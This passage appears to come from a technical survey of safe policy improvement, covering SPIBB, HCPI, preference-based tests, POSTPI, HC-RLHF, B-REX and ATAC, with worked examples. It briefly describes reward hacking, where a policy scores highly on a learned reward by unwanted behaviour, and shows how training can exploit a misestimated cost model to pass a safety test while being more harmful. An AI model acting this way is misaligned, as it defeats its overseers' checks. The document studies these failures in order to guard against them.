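The factor 2^|S| makes N grow in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by changing the proof. It treats a transition with many possible outcomes as a chain of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the action led to state 1, then, if not, whether it led to state 2, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so its probability is easier to estimate, and N grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The paper tightens the result further with an interval for two outcomes, based on the beta distribution. With the other settings as in the small problem, the formulas require the following number of records per pair, in millions.

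| States | Original SPIBB | Yes-or-no chain | Chain with beta interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 17 | 12 |
| 100 | 100 | 21 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 902 | 27 | 22 |

Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are still infeasible, so they chose a practical N for the original method, calculated the ζ it implies, and found the smaller N that gives the same ζ under their bounds. In the gridworld, SPIBB with the beta interval began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data.

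Other work uses knowledge of the environment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (2019) covers states with several features that evolve partly independently. Its bound grows with the number of parameters that describe these features, and its method needed up to ten times fewer samples in experiments. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) also uses known structure to reduce the data SPIBB needs.

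*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the hard threshold with a budget. In each state, the new policy may depart from the baseline as long as the changes in probability, weighted by the uncertainty about each action, stay below a limit. This permits small changes even to rare actions, but Wienhöft and colleagues note that the guarantee relies on an assumption that rarely holds.

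All these methods need the baseline's probabilities, which are often unknown when the baseline is a doctor or another human expert. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* estimates them from the data and proves that this adds to the possible loss. With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, keeping the added loss below 0.1 requires about 25 million trajectories, even if the estimation is allowed to raise the failure probability by ten percentage points. In the paper's experiments, estimating the baseline reduced performance only slightly. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, found that it reduced performance significantly on other tasks.

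Their own algorithm avoids the estimate by recommending an action only if it occurs at least N times in that state and its estimated value is at least that of the current behaviour. If no action qualifies, it returns "defer", and the doctor decides as before. The algorithm needs no formula for what the doctor does, and its bounds don't grow with the number of states and actions. It also changes few decisions, so a clinician can review each change.

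Two recent papers address limits of the approach as a whole. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, point out that existing guarantees mostly cover offline problems with finite tables of states. They prove improvement for algorithms that use learned models of the environment, but these algorithms collect new data during training. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, stress that SPIBB only guarantees performance about as good as the baseline's, and the baseline may itself be dangerous. They add a shield that blocks actions whose worst-case probability of reaching states the user has marked as unsafe is too high. The shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. In most of their experiments, it improved average and worst-case performance, especially with little data.

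### Choosing between the two routes

| | HCPI with the concentration inequality | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|
| What the user must know | probabilities of every policy that collected data, and the required level | the baseline's probabilities |
| Who collected the data | any known policies | the baseline, for the theorem to apply |
| States | finite or infinite, even partly hidden | finite |
| Longer tasks | data needed can grow exponentially with length | for fixed V_max, records per pair grow with 1/(1 − γ)² |
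| Promise, with probability 1 − δ | no returned policy is below the required level | loss of at most ζ |
| When data are scarce | no solution found | baseline copied for rare actions |

Both guarantees assume that the environment stays the same after the data are collected. HCPI's guarantee is stricter, and it suits short tasks or small changes to a policy. SPIBB suits long tasks with a small set of states that recur often. It is of little use for text, where almost every state occurs only once in the data, so SPIBB returns the baseline at any sensible threshold.

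The slack ζ matters most when a company keeps replacing its policy. If it runs SPIBB every month, with the previous month's policy as the new baseline, each step may lose up to ζ. After a year, the policy may be 12ζ below the original even if no guarantee has failed. If the company instead uses HCPI with a fixed required level, every policy has to meet that level, so losses can't accumulate this way. The failure probabilities still add up with either method.

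## How can improvement over a baseline be guaranteed from preferences alone?

In the three-response example, the baseline always gives a and the candidate always gives b. A simple test is to have people compare b with a 50 times and accept b only if it wins at least 32. If b were no better than a, it would win each comparison with probability at most ½, and would win 32 or more in at most 3.2% of datasets. A threshold of 31 would raise that bound to 5.9%, so 32 is the lowest threshold that keeps the failure rate below δ = 0.05.

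With the true rewards, response b wins 60% of its comparisons and passes about a third of the time. It would need about 160 comparisons to pass 80% of the time. Response c can't pass with only four comparisons, because even an equally good response would win all four 6.25% of the time.

The test assumes only that labels are independent and that the better response wins more than half the time, so the shape of the link function doesn't matter. When annotators click at random on one pair in five, FREEHAND's confidence set is no longer valid, but b's chance of passing this test only falls to about 23%.

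### Winning more often with a lower mean reward

The test becomes unreliable once a policy answers many prompts. Suppose a new policy's reward is 2 higher than the baseline's on 70% of prompts and 6 lower on the other 30%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it wins 88% of comparisons on the first group and 0.2% on the second, or 62% overall. Yet its mean reward is 0.4 lower, since 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4. The test accepts this policy 43% of the time with 50 comparisons, and almost always with 1,000 comparisons and the threshold adjusted to match.

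The logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so increasing a loss from 3 to 6 reduces the vote share only slightly. A single annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly would produce the same 62%, so the result doesn't depend on people disagreeing with one another.

A second policy that earns 0.48 more than the baseline on every prompt also wins 62% of its comparisons. If each prompt occurs only once in the data, and nothing about a prompt reveals which group it belongs to, the two policies produce the same distribution of labels. No test can therefore accept one and reject the other, even though the first policy's mean lead over the baseline is −0.4 and the second's is +0.48.

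Observed rewards don't have this problem, because each weighted return in High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI) is correct on average. No estimate of one response's lead over another, computed from k labels on the pair, can be correct on average for every win probability p. The expected value of any such estimate is a polynomial in p, and the lead, log(p/(1 − p)), is not. A test of mean reward therefore needs a further assumption, such as a limit on how far rewards differ or a reward model that uses evidence from one prompt to estimate rewards on another.

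A limit on reward differences is enough by itself for a crude test of improvement. If rewards differ by at most 5, a policy can win at most 63.3% of comparisons against the baseline without having a higher mean reward. It reaches that rate by gaining about 1.76 on 74% of prompts and losing 5 on the rest. Any policy with a true win rate above 63.3% must therefore have a higher mean reward than the baseline.

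| Largest difference in reward | Win rate above which mean reward must be higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% |
| 2 | 52.7% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 73.9% |

A valid test accepts a policy only if a 1 − δ lower bound on its win rate exceeds the value in the table. It would reject the policy with the rare large losses, but with a limit of 5 it would also reject a policy that wins 60% of comparisons on every prompt, however many labels people supplied. The values in the table depend on the logistic curve, whereas the simple version of the test does not depend on the link function.

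### Stored pairs instead of new comparisons

Comparing a candidate's responses with the baseline's usually takes new labels. With only stored labels, an algorithm has to reweight the stored pairs. If the baseline produced both responses in each pair, the algorithm weights the first response's result by π(y|x)/π_b(y|x), where π is the candidate and π_b the baseline. The weighted share of wins then equals, on average, the candidate's win rate against the baseline. If the baseline gives response b 10% of the time and the candidate always gives it, only one pair in ten counts, so 50 usable comparisons take about 500 stored ones. For long responses, the weights vary as widely as they do with observed rewards, and the estimate is still a win rate.

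Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's performance from another policy's data. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue that existing methods fall short when estimating human feedback. Such feedback is sparse and may depend on several underlying factors, unlike a reward that designers define and a system records at every step. Algorithms therefore tend to model the feedback, which makes the guarantee only as good as the model.

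### POSTPI

Tse and colleagues address the mean reward itself. Their algorithm, Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement (POSTPI), takes a preference dataset, an initial policy π_init and a confidence level 1 − δ. It provides the improvement guarantee over the baseline π_init, with performance defined by the ground-truth reward function, which the algorithm never observes.

POSTPI's guarantee is strong because it refers to the ground-truth reward. A test that scored both policies with a fitted reward model and compared the averages would bound the difference only under that model. If the model scored too highly a kind of response that the new policy produces more often, the policy could pass in nearly every dataset and still be worse. The failure probability δ in POSTPI's guarantee therefore has to cover errors in what the algorithm infers about the reward, as well as chance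 variation in the sample used to test the policy.

The two policies with a 62% win rate could both be candidates against the same π_init, with identical label distributions, but an algorithm with this guarantee is allowed to return only one of them. A method that returns new policies must therefore rely on an assumption that distinguishes such cases, and the user has to judge whether that assumption holds for the people who gave the labels.

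POSTPI takes the baseline policy itself, which spares the user the separate estimate of its performance that the HCPI experiments relied on.

Tse and colleagues support the guarantee with theory and with experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, where they report that POSTPI reliably provides it. The simulator computes a true reward, which experimenters can withhold from the algorithm and then use to check each returned policy. Real annotators may have no such reward, because their preferences may be mixed or circular, and then "worse than π_init" has no single meaning to test.

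In robot tasks, the guarantee also has to cover errors in predicting where a candidate that nobody has run would go.

### HC-RLHF: a test on held-out prompts

Two of the POSTPI researchers, Thomas and Niekum, also worked on HC-RLHF, a related method for language models that tests whether a model's responses are harmless enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents the method, which extends Safe RLHF (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness so that annotators needn't weigh one against the other.

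HC-RLHF fits a reward model r to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model C to the harmlessness comparisons, both using the Bradley-Terry likelihood. C is higher for more harmful responses. HC-RLHF aims to maximise the average of r, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average of C at or below a threshold τ.

Like HCPI, the algorithm splits its data, here a set of prompts, into one part for training and one for the test. During training, it replaces the constraint on the average cost with a stricter one:

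$$\hat{\mathbb E}[C]+K\,\hat{S}[C]\le\tau,\qquad K=4\,\frac{t_{B-1}}{\sqrt{B}}+2\,\frac{t_{n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}} .$$

Ê and Ŝ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost over sampled responses, B is the number of samples in one training step, n_s is the number of test prompts, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with the degrees of freedom in its subscript. The factors 4 and 2 are settings that worked well in the experiments. Training enforces the constraint with a penalty whose weight rises while the policy violates the constraint.

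The extra margin guards against the multiple comparisons problem during training. With δ = 0.1, batches of 64 and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.69, so training pushes the mean cost 0.69 standard deviations below the threshold, while the test requires only 0.02 standard deviations.

In the test, the trained model answers the held-out prompts and the cost model scores each answer. If C̄ is the mean and S the standard deviation of these scores, the model passes when

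$$\bar C+\frac{S}{\sqrt{n_s}}\,t_{n_s-1}\le\tau .$$

Otherwise the algorithm returns "no solution found". According to the theorem, the probability of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds τ is at most δ. The proof follows the one for HCPI, with an upper bound on cost in place of a lower bound on performance. Because the t-test is approximate, the paper also gives a version with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires bounded costs.

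### What the HC-RLHF experiments measured

The experiments compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on three language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. Where the cost model rated both answers as safe, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer higher on 70.2% of prompts for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92.2% for Qwen2.5-3B. The cost model rated between 97% and 99% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe. The cost and reward models were also used in training, so these figures mainly show that the optimisation worked.

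GPT-4 was an outside judge for the LLaMA models. The last column below gives the chance of at least as many wins as observed if the two methods were equally good. It is calculated with the win-rate test from the beginning of the section, leaving out ties.

| Prompts and criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins | Chance if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 test prompts, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 | 0.5% |
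| 100 test prompts, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 | 3% |
| 83 safety prompts, overall | 23 | 46 | 14 | 9% |

The evidence for greater helpfulness is good, and for greater harmlessness fair. On the safety prompts, the lead could easily be luck.

To measure the failure rate, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, using the smallest model, δ = 0.1 and τ = 0. Every candidate passed its test and was safe, as measured by the cost model. Having no failures in 30 trials rules out failure rates above 9.5% at 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the promised 10%. The trials are evidence that the pessimistic constraint produces safe candidates, but they don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one, because there were none to reject.

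A second experiment, with one run per setting, used 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test, and lowered τ step by step. Both methods met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. Safe RLHF aims exactly at the threshold, so a small error puts it on the wrong side. The low thresholds are hard to interpret. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses differ in cost by 12, people would judge the lower-cost one more harmful only about once in 160,000 comparisons. No dataset of ordinary size can measure such a difference directly, so these values come from the network's extrapolation.

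### From learned cost to actual harm

The theorem for HC-RLHF bounds the average of the learned function C. Three things can separate this average from the harm people would find.

Comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the cost scale, because adding a constant to every cost leaves them unchanged, as it does with rewards. Suppose the cost model gives harmless answers −1 and harmful ones +3, and a policy gives harmful answers 10% of the time. The mean cost is −0.6, so the policy meets a limit of τ = 0 on mean cost. Adding 2 to all costs raises the mean to 1.4, so the same policy fails. The constant in a trained cost model depends on the initial weights and other details of training.

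Safe RLHF addresses this with additional loss terms that push harmful responses towards higher costs and harmless ones towards lower costs. HC-RLHF deliberately leaves these terms out and keeps the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which makes its threshold of zero arbitrary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) explains that the missing safety labels would give zero a meaning, because calling a trajectory safe amounts to comparing it with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit, whose cost can be defined as zero. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also uses both kinds of feedback. Its method runs the current policy, and people judge which of two trajectories is more harmless and, separately, whether single trajectories are harmless.

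One could also have the candidate and the baseline answer the same test prompts and apply the t-test to the differences in their learned costs. Any constant added to the learned cost cancels in these differences, even if it varies by prompt. The result is a guarantee of improvement in learned cost.

The cost model may also be wrong about particular responses. Suppose a kind of harmful answer has a true cost of +4 but the model scores it −2, while all other answers correctly get −1. Training makes the harmful kind more common because that lowers the learned cost. When it makes up 30% of answers, the learned average is −1.3 and the true average is +0.5. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound is about −1.29, so the policy almost always passes. Holding back prompts can't reveal the error, because the same cost model scores both parts of the data, and adding test prompts only makes the estimate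 of the learned average more precise.

Li and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry cost models tend to underestimate the mean cost, which can make an unsafe policy appear to meet the limit. In many control tasks one accident leads to others, as when a robot that hits an obstacle is more likely to be in danger again soon. A few trajectories therefore have very high total costs, but the fitted model tends to give a more symmetric distribution with a lower mean.

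They attribute this to a model that learns the order of costs but not their size. That claim is too strong if people choose exactly as the model assumes, because vote shares then show size as well. But vote shares show little about very large differences, so the labels do little to keep the worst costs from shrinking towards the rest.

Li and colleagues' remedy is a "dead zone", in which training pushes the costs of unsafe trajectories above a positive margin instead of merely above zero. They prove that at each training step this gives an unsafe trajectory a higher cost than the ordinary loss would, and that the learned distribution has a heavier upper tail. The theorem covers the direction of the correction but not its size, so the mean may still be too low if the margin is small, or too high if it is large.

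The third gap is that the test checks only the average cost. Suppose 98% of answers have a cost of −1 and 2% have a cost of 40. The mean is −0.18, and with 4,000 prompts the upper bound is typically about −0.06, so the policy passes. HC-RLHF's training constraint is stricter. The standard deviation is 5.7, which with K = 0.69 brings the left-hand side to about +3.8, so training would push the policy away from such answers. But the guarantee comes from the test. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes how an average constraint lets very safe answers to some prompts offset harmful answers to others. Its method counts only the violations, prompt by prompt, so extra safety elsewhere can't cancel them.

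Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of cost. Ideally, the new policy's cost would be no higher than the reference policy's at every quantile, so that its median, its worst 10% and its worst 1% would all be at least as good. Since this is hard to enforce, their method, RAD, uses a softer constraint:

$$\int_0^1\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa_0 .$$

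Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, the subscript + replaces negative values with zero, and κ₀ is the required total improvement. Chittepu and colleagues note that a large integral isn't enough to establish the ideal condition. The integral can be large even when the new policy causes the harms that motivate the method. For example, if the reference policy always has a cost of 1, and the new policy has a cost of 0 in 99% of cases and 200 in 1%, the integral is 0.99, almost the highest value possible for a policy with no negative costs. But the mean cost has doubled from 1 to 2, so comparing means would reveal the problem.

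RAD can also weight the quantiles, and in this example concentrating the weight on the worst 1% would bring the integral to zero. Whether the constraint protects against rare disasters depends on the choice of weights. In experiments, models trained with RAD gave less harmful answers than those trained with Safe RLHF, including on HarmBench, a set of test prompts unlike the training data, and remained competitive in helpfulness.

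People can measure actual harm directly by labelling the candidate's own answers. If 45 answers to randomly drawn prompts are all harmless, the share of harmful answers is below 5% with 90% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires about 2,300 answers, all harmless. This test needs no cost model or link function, and its guarantee is directly about human judgement. But it requires new labels for every candidate, which the offline setting rules out.

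### Sampling rewards from a posterior

A different approach treats the unknown reward as a random quantity. One starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible rewards, and updates it with the comparisons to get a posterior. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, made this practical for large networks with a method called B-REX:

1. Train a reward network on comparisons of trajectories, then freeze everything except the last layer. The reward of a state is now w·φ(s), where φ(s) contains the frozen features and w the last layer's weights.
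2. Add up the features along each stored trajectory to get Φ_τ. This has to happen only once.
3. Draw many weight vectors from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region as often as its posterior probability warrants. The likelihood of a comparison that τ_j won against τ_i is σ(β w·(Φ_{τ_j} − Φ_{τ_i})), where β measures how consistently people choose.
4. For the policy in question, find its expected total features Φ_π and compute w·Φ_π for every sampled w.
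5. Sort these values and take the δ-quantile. With δ = 0.05, the policy's performance is above it under 95% of the sampled rewards.

Earlier Bayesian methods learned from demonstrations and had to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each proposed reward, which takes more than ten hours for one Atari game. B-REX is much faster because it needs only a dot product per comparison, and it draws 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. On Atari games, Brown and Niekum found the resulting bounds useful for ranking policies without access to the game score, and possibly for detecting reward hacking, where a policy scores highly on the learned reward by doing something nobody wanted.

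B-REX bounds one policy's performance, but its definition allows any statistic that depends on the policy and the reward. To compare with a baseline, one would compute w·(Φ_π − Φ_baseline) for each sample of the reward weights w and return the new policy only if the δ-quantile of these differences is at least zero. Taking the difference within each sample cancels much of the uncertainty, because the same uncertain weights affect both policies.

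The resulting 95% is a probability over rewards, given the labels that people actually supplied, whereas the 1 − δ of the improvement guarantee is a probability over datasets, with the true reward fixed. The three-response example shows the difference under a prior in which each response's lead over a is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 599 wins in 1,000, the 5% quantile for b is 0.29, the same as the lower bound computed earlier without a prior. In the unlucky dataset where c wins three of its four comparisons, the quantile for c is about −0.7, while the earlier bound was −1.11. The true lead is −1, so the earlier bound holds but the Bayesian bound does not.

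This happens whenever c wins three or four comparisons, which is 6.2% of datasets, slightly more than 5%. The failure rate is far higher if c's true lead is unlikely under the prior. If the lead were −3, the bound would be wrong in every dataset, because the quantile never drops below −2.4, even after four losses. The bound does hold 95% of the time across problems drawn from the prior. It is the more natural statement for a user who trusts the prior, since it concerns the policy and the data at hand. But if the user can't defend the prior, they have no failure rate to rely on until there are enough comparisons to outweigh it.

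Freezing the features adds a risk that the posterior doesn't measure. B-REX samples only the last layer and treats the features as correct, although the network may have learned them from the same few comparisons. If no frozen feature separates a harmful behaviour from a harmless one, each of the 100,000 samples gives both the same reward, and the narrow spread makes the result look more certain than it is. Later Bayesian work, such as *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), puts a posterior on the environment's dynamics as well as the reward, but it collects new comparisons as it learns.

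### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward aside and limits how far a new policy may move from an old one. The method starts with a safe policy π₀, an optimised but untested policy π_t, and a tolerance α for the expected loss. The loss might be 1 for an answer with a false claim and 0 otherwise.

The method caps the likelihood ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) between the deployed policy π and the safe policy π₀ at some value β, which is unrelated to the KL weight. Raising β lets the deployed policy move further from the safe policy and closer to the new one. Suppose the safe policy gives responses a, b and c with probabilities 90%, 9% and 1%, and only c causes a loss, of 1. With β = 5, the deployed policy can give b at most 45% of the time and c at most 5%, so its expected loss is at most 0.05.

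Nobody knows the safe policy's exact loss, so the method estimates it from stored records. It reweights each record by the likelihood ratio, as HCPI does, and adds a conservative correction. Starting from the safe end, it raises β and stops before the estimated loss exceeds α. Every more cautious policy must also meet the limit, which guards against choosing an aggressive policy whose estimated loss is low only by chance. The proof accounts for choosing β from the same data. To deploy the result, the method draws candidate answers and rejects some so that the rest follow the capped distribution. This needs no retraining, and the same pair of policies can serve users with different tolerances.

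Prinster and colleagues prove a guarantee for finite samples. It requires bounded losses and stable calibration, meaning that replacing one record changes the outcome only a little. They tested the approach on medical question answering, active learning with constraints and the design of biological molecules. In the molecule design tests, a moderate limit on risk sometimes led to better designs, because the system wasted fewer trials on molecules that couldn't be made.

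The guarantee limits the expected loss only on average over calibration datasets. With α = 0.05, a procedure could deploy a policy with zero expected loss in 90% of datasets and one with an expected loss of 0.5 in the other 10%. Markov's inequality converts the guarantee into a high-probability bound, under which the deployed policy's expected loss is ρ or more in at most a fraction α/ρ of datasets. Using this bound to limit expected losses of 0.05 or more to 5% of datasets would require an α of 0.0025.

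Conformal Policy Control needs a recorded loss for each of the safe policy's answers, such as a fact-checker's verdict. Comparisons could supply this loss if an answer gets a loss of 1 whenever people prefer another answer from the safe policy. The safe policy then has an expected loss of exactly ½ against itself, so the tolerance has to be slightly higher, perhaps 0.55, to leave room for the correction. This would limit how often the new policy loses comparisons. The policy that gains 2 on 70% of prompts and loses 6 on the rest would satisfy this limit, with an expected loss of 0.38.

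## How do the two kinds of guarantee differ, and does one imply the other?

Formally, the improvement guarantee is the special case of the suboptimality bound in which the target policy is the baseline and ε is zero. But the theorems for pessimistic algorithms such as FREEHAND give a positive ε that nobody can calculate. A safety test, by contrast, is designed to ensure no loss against one chosen policy, and it gives no information about any other.

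| | Suboptimality bound | Improvement guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | a target policy, often the best one the data cover | a baseline policy |
| Who chooses it | nobody has to, since the bound holds for any target | the user, beforehand |
| Allowed loss | ε | none, or a small slack |
| Can the user calculate it? | rarely, because ε contains unknown constants and a coverage coefficient | yes, the user sets δ and the test has an explicit threshold |
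| Coverage needed | of the target | none for validity, but a new policy passes only with good data on how it differs from the baseline |
| May the algorithm decline? | no | yes |
| With little data | ε exceeds the range of rewards, so the bound excludes nothing | the baseline stays in use |

The coverage coefficient is unknown even when rewards are observed. Jiang and Xie explain that it depends on which states a policy would visit, and therefore on how the environment responds to actions that may be rare in the data.

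### Two counterexamples

The improvement guarantee does not imply a useful suboptimality bound. An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the baseline satisfies that guarantee with δ = 0, however far the baseline is from the best policy. In the three-response example, where a, b and c have rewards 0, 0.4 and −1 and the baseline always gives a, the baseline's reward is 0.4 below the best policy's. If b's reward were 4, the gap would be 4.

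Conversely, a suboptimality bound does not imply improvement over the baseline. Suppose the baseline gives b every time. A learned policy that gives b 80% of the time and a 20% of the time has performance 0.32. It satisfies a suboptimality bound with ε = 0.1 because it is within 0.1 of the best policy, but it is 0.08 worse than the baseline. The shortfall from the baseline can exceed ε if the data don't cover the baseline. Suppose the baseline always gives a response d, which has reward 1 and appears in no comparison. The best covered policy still gives b, so a policy within 0.1 of it may be 0.7 worse than the baseline.

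A suboptimality bound of ε does imply improvement when some covered target beats the baseline by at least ε. With a as the baseline and b as the target, this condition holds for any ε up to 0.4. But to use this, the user would have to know both ε and the target's lead over the baseline, and the user was supposed to learn that lead from the comparisons.

### Subtracting the baseline's reward

Pessimism on its own can replace a good policy with a worse one. Suppose the comparisons show that response d's lead over response a is between 0.3 and 0.7 and response e's lead over a is between 0.32 and 0.38, and the true leads are 0.5 and 0.35. A pessimistic algorithm that measures performance relative to a returns e, because e's lowest possible lead is 0.32 and d's is 0.3. If the baseline always gives d, switching to e lowers performance by 0.15.

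The result changes if the algorithm ranks policies by their worst-case lead over d. If every combination of values in the two ranges is possible, e's worst-case lead over d is 0.32 − 0.7 = −0.38. The lead of d over itself is 0, so the algorithm keeps d. Without pessimism, the algorithm would subtract the same amount for every policy, so the choice of baseline wouldn't affect the ranking. Under pessimism, that amount varies with the candidate reward, so subtracting it can change which policy has the best worst case. Jiang and Xie describe a related effect, in which maximising the worst-case return and minimising the worst-case regret select different policies.

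This suggests running FREEHAND with the baseline π_b as the reference. For each candidate reward r, the policy's score is

$$G_b(\pi;r)=J(\pi;r)-J(\pi_b;r),$$

and V(π) is the lowest such score over the confidence set ℛ. The baseline scores exactly 0 under every reward, so V(π_b) = 0. The returned policy π̂ has the highest V, which is therefore at least 0. If the true reward r* is in ℛ, then

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_b)=G_b(\hat\pi;r^*)\;\ge\;V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;V(\pi_b)=0 .$$

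Since r* is in ℛ with probability at least 1 − δ, this inequality is the improvement guarantee. Zhan and colleagues obtain the same inequality from their theorem, whose coverage coefficient is 0 when the target is also the reference. They cite this as a reason to use the distribution of the stored trajectories as the reference, since the learned policy is then guaranteed to perform at least as well as the data.

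The direct argument does not require coverage or the factor κ, which accounts for the flatness of the link function. The suboptimality bound still holds for every other target, so one run of the algorithm has both guarantees.

### Conditions for the bridge

The argument linking the two guarantees requires the true reward to be in the confidence set, so it needs realizability, the right link function and a large enough slack ζ. A user who can bound the size of the reward class can calculate a valid slack from the likelihood-ratio argument for FREEHAND. This slack is log(M/δ) for M candidate rewards, and 1 + log(𝒩(1/N)/δ) for an infinite class with bracketing number 𝒩(1/N).

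For a large model, this slack makes the guarantee true but useless. With linear rewards on 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, log 𝒩 is of order 4,096 × 13 ≈ 53,000. A reward that scores all responses equally gives every label a probability of ½, so its total log-likelihood is −69,000. If the best-fitting reward has an average loss of 0.5 per comparison, its total is −50,000. The difference of 19,000 is well within the slack, so the constant reward stays in the confidence set. Under that reward all policies perform equally, so no policy has a worst-case lead over the baseline above 0, and the algorithm can return the baseline.

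The baseline also has to be among the policies that the algorithm searches. FREEHAND searches all policies, including those that depend on the whole history, but a practical program searches only the policies that its network can represent. If the baseline is a set of logs, it may not match the behaviour of any policy. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and a company stores only the successful runs. The average reward in the logs is 1, but no policy has an expected reward above 0.5.

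The subtracted expectation must also be exact. Estimating it by averaging over stored trajectories adds the sampling error that Zhan and colleagues allow for, which is about 0.02 for 10,000 trajectories and rewards between 0 and 1. The worst-case reward depends on the same sample, so a full proof would also need a term for the size of the reward class. For text, the sampling error can easily be reduced by sampling more responses from the baseline.

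Unknown dynamics break the argument in a way that is easy to repair. Zhan and colleagues' version for this case evaluates the new policy in each candidate transition model, but it takes the reference's reward from real trajectories. The baseline then no longer scores 0, because a wrong model can make it look worse than it is. With the baseline as both target and reference, the reward term in their bound disappears, but the term for transition errors remains and allows a loss that shrinks like 1/√N. The repair is to evaluate both policies in the same model and maximise

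$$\min_{r,P}\big[J(\pi;r,P)-J(\pi_b;r,P)\big].$$

The baseline again scores 0 for every reward r and transition model P, and the inequality holds whenever the true reward and transition model are both in their confidence sets. This requires knowing the baseline's action probabilities, because its logs record only what happened in the real environment.

### The same idea with observed rewards

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the same subtraction when rewards are recorded. Their algorithm, ATAC, compares each policy π with the data-collecting policy μ. An adversary, the critic, chooses a value function f, which estimates the total reward to come after each action. It makes

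$$\mathcal L(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal E(\pi,f),\qquad \mathcal L(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big],$$

as small as possible. ℒ is the apparent advantage of π's actions over the recorded ones, and ℰ measures how badly f conflicts with the recorded rewards and transitions. The weight β ≥ 0 sets how much such conflicts count. The policy then maximises ℒ against this critic.

The true value function of π has ℰ = 0 and ℒ = (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(μ)), where γ is the discount factor. The critic's minimum can't be higher than this, so the policy's score is a lower bound on its true improvement over μ, scaled by 1 − γ. If π = μ, then ℒ is 0 for every f. The highest-scoring policy therefore scores at least 0 and is no worse than μ, for every β. Cheng and colleagues call this property robust policy improvement. It holds even for β = 0, when the algorithm ignores rewards and only imitates the data.

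Zhan and colleagues subtract a reference because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The other algorithm does so for a different reason, so they call its similarity to their own superficial, but the proof of improvement is the same for both.

The exact result of Cheng and colleagues assumes unlimited data, a class of value functions that contains the true one, and a policy class that contains μ. With N recorded steps, the average of f(s, μ) − f(s, a) over the recorded actions is no longer exactly 0, and the critic can exploit the difference. The bound becomes

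$$J(\mu)-J(\bar\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac dN}+\frac{\beta V_{\max}^2\,d}{(1-\gamma)N}+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}},$$

where π̄ is the returned policy, V_max bounds total reward, d measures the size of the function classes and ε_opt is the error of the policy search. So with finite data, ATAC guarantees only a small loss. The choice of β also involves a trade-off. Their suboptimality theorem for other targets sets β in proportion to N^(2/3), which makes the second term here shrink like N^(−1/3). Keeping the loss against μ at 1/√N requires a β of order √N or less.

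Their experiments on D4RL, a collection of simulated control tasks, include a version of ATAC with ordinary pessimism, which doesn't subtract μ's value. In 16 of the 24 datasets, a trained program or a random policy collected the data, or experts did. On these, the final policy of the ordinary version scored below the data-collecting policy 6 times, sometimes by half. ATAC did so twice, by about 1 and 2 points out of roughly 100. (For both versions, Cheng and colleagues chose β by trying policies in the simulator.)

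The other eight datasets contain human demonstrations or a mixture that includes imitations of them. ATAC scored below the data-collecting policy on all eight, with 53 points against 208 in one case and 0.1 against 86 in another. None of the competing algorithms improved on the data-collecting policy either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their policy class can't represent the behaviour in these data. If so, the guarantee didn't hold because it requires the baseline to be among the candidate policies.

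### What LEASE guarantees

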